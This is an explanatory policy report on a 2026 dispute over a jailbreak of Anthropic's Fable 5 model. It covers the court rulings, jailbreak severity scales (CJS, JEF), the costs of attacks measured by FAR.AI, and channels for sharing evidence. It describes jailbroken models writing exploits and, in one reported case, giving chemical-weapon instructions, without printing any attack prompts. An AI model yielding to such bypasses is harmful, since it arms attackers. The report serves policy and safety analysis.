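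Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to answer the memo, although the government later filed all its evidence publicly. The statute required Hegseth to conclude that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

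The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days after notice of its exclusion to go to that court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April the judges refused to pause the designation. They compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

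On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

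Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 Act, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so an open refusal to allow certain uses can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the other listed acts involve deliberate subversion through deception and that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. Her reading seems more natural, because almost every supplier arranges how its product works and limits its use by contract.

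The two courts were working from different statutes, so their rulings do not flatly contradict each other on the law. Judge Lin's statute, the older one, refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is harder to apply to a company arguing openly over a contract. But the courts viewed the same behaviour very differently. Judge Lin saw no reason to suspect sabotage, while the majority in Washington thought Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions was reason enough to worry about the next version of Claude.

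For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

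The Pentagon feared losing control of a useful product, and none of this litigation was about whether Claude was too dangerous to release. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he announced the designation, and had threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. Commerce's concern in June was that other people would gain control of such a product. The rulings therefore help show how judges treat thin evidence, but they offer little guidance on whether a jailbreak justifies a restriction.

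### How far judges should defer

Judges have good reasons to defer to officials on security. Officials have intelligence reports and specialists to interpret them, and a judge may have neither. Officials also have to predict what an enemy will do, and nobody can prove a prediction in advance. In 2010 the Supreme Court accepted that the government does not need hard proof of every link when it tries to prevent a future harm. And if a judge wrongly lifts a restriction and an attack follows, voters cannot remove the judge. The majority in Anthropic's case used this kind of reasoning when it called for "more deference" on national-security assessments, a phrase CCIA quotes.

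The opposing argument is that a judge can defer only to a judgment that someone has made and explained. In the DJI ruling, for example, the judges accepted a thin inference about subsidies but would not uphold a finding whose reasons they had not seen. Judge Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference, but wrote that its case failed even with maximum deference. Deference rests on expertise, but Michael's memo got a basic technical fact wrong that Anthropic could have corrected in a day.

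This second argument is stronger. Officials could still be cautious, but they would have to write down what they know and what they infer from it. A judge should usually defer to a forecast, such as officials' expectation in June that worse bypasses would follow, if it comes from people who have studied the model. But whether Amazon's technique had already unlocked Mythos's full abilities is a question of fact that can be tested, and a judge need not accept the government's word on it against unrebutted evidence.

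The record can be short and confidential. A dated test report from CAISI or the NSA that lists the models compared and the reasons for rejecting a milder measure would give a judge something to review in private. In an emergency, officials could write a short version and complete it within days. If the government evaluated the models before the order, as Kessler testified, it should already have the material. But Congress exempted export decisions from ordinary review, so Kessler may never have to show that material to a court.

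### What the senators asked for

Congress could require such a record. In their letter of 3 August, which Senator Gillibrand's office published, the five senators asked what "remedy and rebuttal process" a company would have. They wanted to know:

- what notice the company gets and how it can submit technical evidence
- how officials protect its confidential business information
- how long officials have to decide, and when they can use emergency powers
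- how the company can fix the problem, and how it can ask for reconsideration or appeal.

The senators also wanted officials to distinguish isolated jailbreaks, fixable flaws and unacceptable capabilities in the same way for all developers with similar models. They asked for criteria but did not suggest any. Each category would call for different evidence. Testers could show that a jailbreak is isolated by recording where the technique stops working. The developer could show that a flaw is fixable by repairing it and letting somebody else attack the repair. To show that a capability is unacceptable, officials would need to test the model without safeguards and explain why no available safeguard is good enough. Amazon's finding would have been hard to classify because the two sides disagreed about which category it belonged to.

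They argued that unpredictable restrictions help China because customers will choose models they expect to keep. As evidence, they cited a rough doubling of one Chinese AI company's share price after the June order. The timing suggests a link, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. They also wrote that a company hacked by OpenAI's models had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. That is a real drawback of strict safeguards, but it has little to do with the government's procedure.

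The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration does not appear to have answered publicly. All five senators are Democrats, and in a Senate with a Republican majority they could not force officials to reply. The senators said the executive order's voluntary review was no substitute for a law, and offered to work with the administration on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework".

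### The European procedure

The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each access request, and set a deadline.

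A panel of independent scientists can also trigger an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. If Amazon's researchers had taken their finding to this panel, the scientists could have examined it and sent the Commission a written account, which would have been easier to check than a phone call between a chief executive and a minister.

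If a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. "Substantiated" is vague, but it implies that the Commission must have some evidence. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments legally binding. Anthropic made its commitments to Lutnick at a similar stage of its talks, but its models were already off the market.

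The Act also gives developers the same procedural rights that EU law gives companies selling other products. An order must state its exact grounds and how the company can appeal. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the order takes effect, and it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. The Commission must also send a developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

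These rights have limits. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so a French or German intelligence agency with secret evidence against a model would act under national law, which may give the developer much weaker rights. In an urgent case, the Commission can also act without waiting the ten days, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It could have withdrawn a model like Fable 5 the same afternoon, but it would have had to state its exact grounds in the order.

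## Scoring the severity of a safeguard bypass

Officials who must state their exact grounds for withdrawing a model need a way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The word "jailbreak" covers both a trick that gets a model to point out bugs in a student's homework and a prompt that gets it to write ransomware for anyone who asks. When the June controls ended, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Cybersecurity Dive considered such a standard an important precondition for any formal review of models.

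In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. That same month, officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. If every model has jailbreaks, finding one cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, but measuring its severity might.

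### The draft CJS scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

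| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help that existing tools or weaker models also give | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
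| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

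Capability gain has a maximum score of 4. Anthropic's post sets out the intermediate scores and the totals needed for each level in separate tables. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a basic attack on databases that many tutorials explain, is CJS-0.

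Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces attacks few human hackers could write, but that only an expert prompter can operate, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those three.

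### Adding up the scores

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Addition works when each extra point multiplies the severity by a fixed factor. For example, if each point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as serious, two extra points make it nine times as serious. Adding points therefore has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities, which makes sense because a technique that does twice as much damage to each of twice as many targets does about four times the damage overall.

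If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they did not already have, it doesn't matter how many targets it works on or how many people know about it, but a simple sum would still award points for both. The draft therefore stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. A zero for breadth does not stop the scoring, because a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do harm.

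Adding the scores can also rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose, for illustration, that each axis runs from 0 to 4. A widely known prompt that saves beginners a little time on many tasks might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. A secret technique that finds one catastrophic flaw in the software of every major bank, but takes great skill to use, might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, for a total of 4.

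The draft deals with the bank example by letting the scorer raise the level. Anthropic lists three possible reasons:

- A single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with others that remain open.

The scorer cannot lower the level, so the famous prompt would keep its inflated rating. Anthropic says the scorer can raise the level because the rubric may underestimate the real risk. The rubric might just as easily overestimate it, but a company rating a jailbreak of its own product would be tempted to use any power to lower the result. The rule limits only the last step, so a company that wanted a low rating could still give the jailbreak a zero for capability gain, which would end the scoring.

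### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one malicious line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and scored 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, as Proper Sky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* explains.

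Anthropic describes three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak in those cases gives an attacker something extremely valuable, so Anthropic rates it as more severe. The third case is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in all three cases, but in the third the jailbreak adds no capability, so Anthropic rates it CJS-0.

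The 2021 cases also show why the scorer needs some discretion. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, even though the flaw endangered a large part of the internet. The scorer could raise the level because Log4Shell was a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

Log4Shell itself still scores 10 because that score describes what an attacker can do to an unpatched system. A hospital running an old version of Log4j is in no less danger than in 2021, but a jailbroken model no longer adds to that danger. A CJS rating therefore needs a date. Scanners that could detect Log4Shell appeared within days of its disclosure, so a rating from early December 2021 would have been out of date by Christmas.

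### The June finding on the four axes

The two sides described Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 so differently that it could have landed at either end of the scale.

| Axis | Anthropic and its supporters | The government and its defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Little or none, since every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit | Some or all of Mythos's cyber abilities |
| Breadth | One borderline behaviour | A way through the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos |
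| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, since Amazon's researchers did several steps by hand, according to Moussouris | No detailed public claim |
| Discoverability | Low, since Amazon reported the technique privately | High, since researchers found it within two days and other companies may have found one too |

The two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, it would score CJS-0. If the bypass gave attackers access to all of Mythos's capabilities, it would score at or near the maximum for capability gain and high for breadth. The sides also disagreed about breadth, but that matters only if there is some capability gain.

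Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block makes its position a little harder to defend. The company sorts cyber work into four categories: prohibited uses (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It rates finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk but developing exploits as high-risk, and Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic can reply that the scale measures what attackers gain, and that attackers could have got the same exploit from Claude Haiku 4.5. An official might answer that a safeguard that let through one high-risk output could let through a worse one.

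The June finding also exposes a gap in the rules for scoring discoverability. A technique scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, but receives the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's technique was confidential, yet its researchers had found it in no more than two days. Its score would depend on whether the scorer considered who already knew the technique or how easily others could soon find it.

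The scale rates known jailbreaks, so it does not address the officials' forecast that worse ones would follow. Even a CJS-0 jailbreak could be a sign that a model's safeguards are weak.

FAR.AI is an AI safety nonprofit that tests models for many developers. In July 2026, its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranked four models by how much it costs to break their safeguards. FAR.AI needed only $58 to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject it tested, and $24 for cyber alone. It found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. A cost of $14,000 is not much of an obstacle for a foreign intelligence service. These costs give officials some idea of how soon a worse jailbreak might appear, but they don't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do.

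### CVSS, the scale for software flaws

According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and those of 9.0 and above are "critical". Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, so its record gives some idea of how a scale for jailbreaks might work.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the designers of the latest version sorted about 15 million possible combinations of characteristics into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups, rather than simply adding up points. The designers used the answers to rank the groups from least to most severe, and experts then chose where each severity label should begin.

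The CJS drafters could do something similar. Experts who directly compared the famous beginner's prompt with the secret bank technique would be unlikely to rank the prompt higher. If each of the four axes had five steps, there would be 625 possible combinations. The 125 with no capability gain would all be CJS-0, leaving 500 for experts to sort into groups and rank.

Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS measures severity "in a vacuum", without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, used to set repair deadlines for federal agencies with CVSS scores, but has replaced them with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Another system, EPSS, estimates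 the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that teams using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

The CJS draft could repeat some of these mistakes. A jailbreak that worked on both a shop's customer-service chatbot and an AI agent that controls a company's live systems would get the same rating in both cases, although the second is far more dangerous. None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, but Anthropic's example in June of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was actively using to devastate power grids or banks.

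This second omission should be easier to correct for AI than for ordinary software. A software company often cannot see attacks on its customers' computers, but the developer of a closed model usually has records of how people use it. The developer could search these records for a newly reported technique and add what it finds to the rating, although officials would still have to trust the search.

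A common scale can still be useful despite these weaknesses. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS remains valuable as a shared language, and that the worst outcome would be for every developer and regulator to invent its own scale. The trouble began when organisations treated the score as a decision without considering their own circumstances.

### 0DIN's JEF score

A scale for jailbreaks already existed before Anthropic published its draft. 0DIN, which pays researchers for the jailbreaks they report, scores them from 0 to 10 with a formula that it explains in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

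JEF score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak works on.
- BM is the share of tested models that it works on.
- RT is the share of tested subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text, that it works on.
- FD is the average quality of the answers it produces.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 developers, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers have an average quality of 80%. Its score is:

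1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

If the jailbreak worked on only one subject and could not be adapted to others, 0DIN would set RT to zero and the score would fall to 4.95.

0DIN measures answers with standard tests. One compares a model's answer with the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book and calculates how much of the wording matches. Others look for specific details in answers about drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax. Two people who run the same test on the same answer should get the same result, but users of the CJS draft could easily disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert. 0DIN can also extend the system easily. Its *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that a new type of score takes only one new module of code.

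JEF doesn't account for what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anyone can borrow a Harry Potter book from a library, so a model that recites the first chapter gives an attacker nothing new. The test is still useful because it shows how thoroughly the safeguard has failed. The CJS scale measures what attackers gain from the failure.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. If Amazon's technique had also got past safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, its JEF score would have risen because it affected more developers, but its capability gain on the CJS scale would have fallen because more models offered the same help. A government would find JEF more useful for judging how well safeguards work across the industry, and the CJS scale more useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model. 0DIN's five standard tests do not include hacking, so they could not have measured the quality of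 what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

### Objections to the draft

Companies are writing the scale that will rate their own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for their own flaws. The newsletter would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its guides to software security, which is already developing a broader scale called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

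The companies can fairly reply that they know more than anyone about how jailbreaks work and that no government had offered a scale of its own. This justifies letting them write a first draft, but not letting them score their own models without a check. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and so has seen this from the researchers' side, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they report and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A published scale would at least let a researcher point to the axis on which the developer's score looks wrong.

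A more fundamental objection is that the draft lets marginal uplift decide the result, although the industry had not settled what to compare a model with. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, called the choice of baseline "an open question". The CJS draft uses the tools already available as the baseline, as Anthropic had done in June to defend Fable 5.

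As those tools improve, the scale will give lower ratings to equally powerful jailbreaks. By December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges and refused none of the tasks. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, might therefore show little capability gain on similar tasks and receive a low rating. That rating would be a reasonable guide to whether withdrawing Fable 5 would help, but it would badly understate the overall danger from AI hacking.

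The draft should also specify whether "existing tools" include other models that have been jailbroken. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards for $24. If the jailbroken Grok's answers count as available to everyone, one developer's weak safeguards will lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in other developers' models. If they do not count, the scale will exaggerate what an attacker gains from a new jailbreak.

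The draft covers only cyberattacks, and it would be hard to extend to biological weapons. A software company can fix a flaw once it learns of it, but nobody can make people immune to a new disease in a few days. A narrow jailbreak that revealed one crucial step might also be enough to cause a disaster, so a low score for breadth would be less reassuring. Separate scales for different dangers may work better, provided officials can compare the top levels.

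*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a much wider scale, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities. The scale would rate models rather than jailbreaks, so officials would still need something like the CJS scale to decide what to do when a model's required safeguards failed.

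For governments, the draft's biggest gap is that it does not specify who decides the final score or which level would justify a restriction. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but that promise applies only to Anthropic, and a group of companies could not have bound the government anyway. Officials would have to choose their own threshold, and CISA's experience with CVSS suggests that they should not rely on the level alone. A CJS-3 jailbreak that the developer can block the same day may need no order, while one that criminals are using and nobody can fix might justify immediate withdrawal.

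### Developments since July 2026

Anthropic soon began to use similar language in its own reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top CJS level, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below, which are also serious.

Anthropic also decided to let every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and it would no longer require a jailbreak with the newer model. Officials cannot use a severity scale for jailbreaks to judge whether a developer was right to permit a use, so they would also have to examine the list of blocked uses.

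In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's involvement makes a common industry scale more likely, but its members are developers, so the objection about companies rating themselves still applies.

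The US government does not appear to have publicly endorsed either scale or announced a level at which it would act. Politico reported in June that a joint method for judging jailbreaks was part of the deal under discussion, and officials may be using one privately. Microsoft, which helped with the CJS draft, argues in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, that governments should build on industry practice while keeping authority over the requirements. Companies could then keep improving the four axes, but officials would have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before they restrict a model, and defend that decision in public.

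## Channels for sharing and checking technical evidence

A severity scale helps only if the people using it have looked at the same jailbreak. In June, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, and officials separately checked the finding with the NSA. The company and the officials then spent the afternoon of 12 June arguing about it by phone.

A channel is a route for this kind of evidence that both sides agree on before they need it. It has to do five things:

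- carry the finding to the developer, including the exact prompts and the version of the model
- let both sides reproduce the finding
- protect each side's secrets
- set a deadline for each step
- record what the two sides agreed.

A written record of the calls could have prevented the argument over whether Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. If someone had emailed both sides a short summary after each call, either side could have corrected any mistake in it the same day.

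### Testing agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the US government since August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI entered testing agreements in May 2026.

Developers give CAISI their models, sometimes before release and often with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and that some tests may happen in classified settings. These agencies give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among the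 taskforce's members, along with the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

The tests are meant to help officials better understand what models can do and to help developers improve their products voluntarily. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. But the administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how soon a developer gets its results or whether it can dispute them. Tests of models with their safeguards removed also cannot check a finding like Amazon's.

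The bigger weakness is that nobody has to use the channel. CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order and already had a working relationship with Anthropic. It could have run Amazon's prompts with Anthropic's engineers before the letter went out, but it is unclear whether it did.

### What Anthropic promised in June

When the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments that would fill some of these gaps. It promised to:

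- give government partners early access to its most advanced models and to the safeguards that come with them
- assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response
- provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power, for government testing and research.

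Access to safeguards is the most useful of these channels, because officials could then try a bypass on the product customers will get. Joint teams of government and developer staff would also help, although a developer's engineer who knows where a safeguard is weak might steer the testers elsewhere. To guard against this, the testers could work alone first, then with the engineers, and record both results.

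The promises depend heavily on Anthropic's judgment. The company decides which models advance the frontier enough to qualify and which jailbreaks are "significant", and it set no deadlines. An agreed CJS level could replace "significant", and jailbreaks above that level could have a reporting deadline of perhaps 24 hours.

Anthropic told the government what it would share, but the government did not publicly promise to share its own findings with Anthropic. If another company calls the White House about a jailbreak, Anthropic could still learn what officials think of it only after others do.

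### The federal clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Companies and government agencies report flaws, many of which AI models have found. Engineers check the reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help distribute repairs.

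Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software rather than jailbreaks of AI models, so it would have been little use in the June dispute. But Anthropic has promised to take part, and a working clearinghouse would reduce the danger from every model by getting software flaws fixed sooner.

The AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse receives reports through a system at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software flaws since 1988. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also said that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for hackers.

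Finding flaws was already easier than fixing them. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris noted that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs (about 6%) on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had been patched. The Gold Eagle initiative cannot order anyone to fix the rest. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate.

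Companies may also hesitate to report. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warned that reporting could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The programme relies on a 2015 law that gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, that law was due to expire in September 2026, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

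### Public reporting programmes

Anyone who finds a jailbreak of Fable 5 that helps with hacking can now report it to Anthropic through HackerOne, a website that companies use to receive security reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise this programme because researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the programme does not pay them, so someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to sell it.

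Most other programmes are much more restrictive. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and promise secrecy. Anthropic's secrecy terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who discovers that one prompt works on both companies' models may therefore be unsure whether it is legal to warn both companies.

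Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Companies may ignore such reports partly because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them.

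Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period for repairs. This would have suited Amazon's finding well, since Anthropic and the government would have received the same report and grade. In July, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. That is a sensible start, but it adds work for analysts who are already supposed to handle Gold Eagle's reports.

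### Ways to handle secrecy

None of these channels fully solves the problem of checking a classified finding. Each developer could have a few engineers with security clearances read the government's evidence and look for mistakes. Clearances can take months, so companies would have to arrange them well before a dispute. A cleared engineer might also learn how a bypass works and be forbidden to tell the colleagues who have to fix it. Officials would need to decide in advance which details the engineer may share.

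Officials could also write an unclassified summary. American criminal courts have used such summaries since 1980, when Congress let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant could still mount substantially the same defence. A similar test would work well for AI, with the summary giving the developer enough detail to act on. A summary with only the statement "A partner got past the safeguards" would not meet that test. Officials could provide enough detail with a statement such as "The technique produced working exploits for 3 of 20 unpublished flaws, with 50 attempts at each", without revealing the flaws or the partner.

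Alternatively, a developer could bring its model to a government facility, where officials would run their secret tests while a cleared engineer checked that they had set the model up properly. This would keep the tests from the developer without letting the government keep the model. The arrangement works well for measuring capability but less well for testing safeguards that depend on monitoring customers over several weeks, because an isolated copy has no customers.

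The most ambitious option is a neutral panel of experts that sees both sides' evidence. The government would give the panel its test and threshold before running the test, so that nobody could change them afterwards. The developer would give the panel access to its safeguards and usage records. The panel would then answer narrow questions of fact, such as whether a technique still works on more dangerous requests, or whether models already on sale can do the same thing in a similar number of attempts. It would publish its answers and keep the supporting evidence secret.

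A panel should not decide how much risk the country ought to accept, because that is a political choice. It would also be hard to staff, because most people who know enough about frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or have worked for the agencies whose evidence they would be judging. Moussouris was well qualified to judge Amazon's report, but Anthropic had chosen her. Officials would have given more weight to the same conclusion from a panel whose members were acceptable to both sides.

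### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried a combination of these methods for about a decade. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it was selling to British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and could study Huawei's source code. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. In response, the government set up an oversight board chaired by a British intelligence official, with members from government, telephone companies and Huawei. The board published a report every year, and outside auditors checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

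The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects that the centre had found in Huawei's software engineering. One version of a product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common security component, so an engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state, a conclusion that would have been hard to reach without seeing the code.

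But the centre had trouble confirming that the code it examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program was too messy to produce the same result each time. The centre also could not make Huawei fix anything. In 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before, and that the board could give only limited assurance about the risk to national security.

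In July 2020 the British government ordered Huawei's equipment removed from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to replace its chip suppliers, and officials doubted they could manage the security of the redesigned products. Ten years of shared evidence did not prevent the ban, but it let officials explain what was wrong with the products separately from what they feared the Chinese state might do later.

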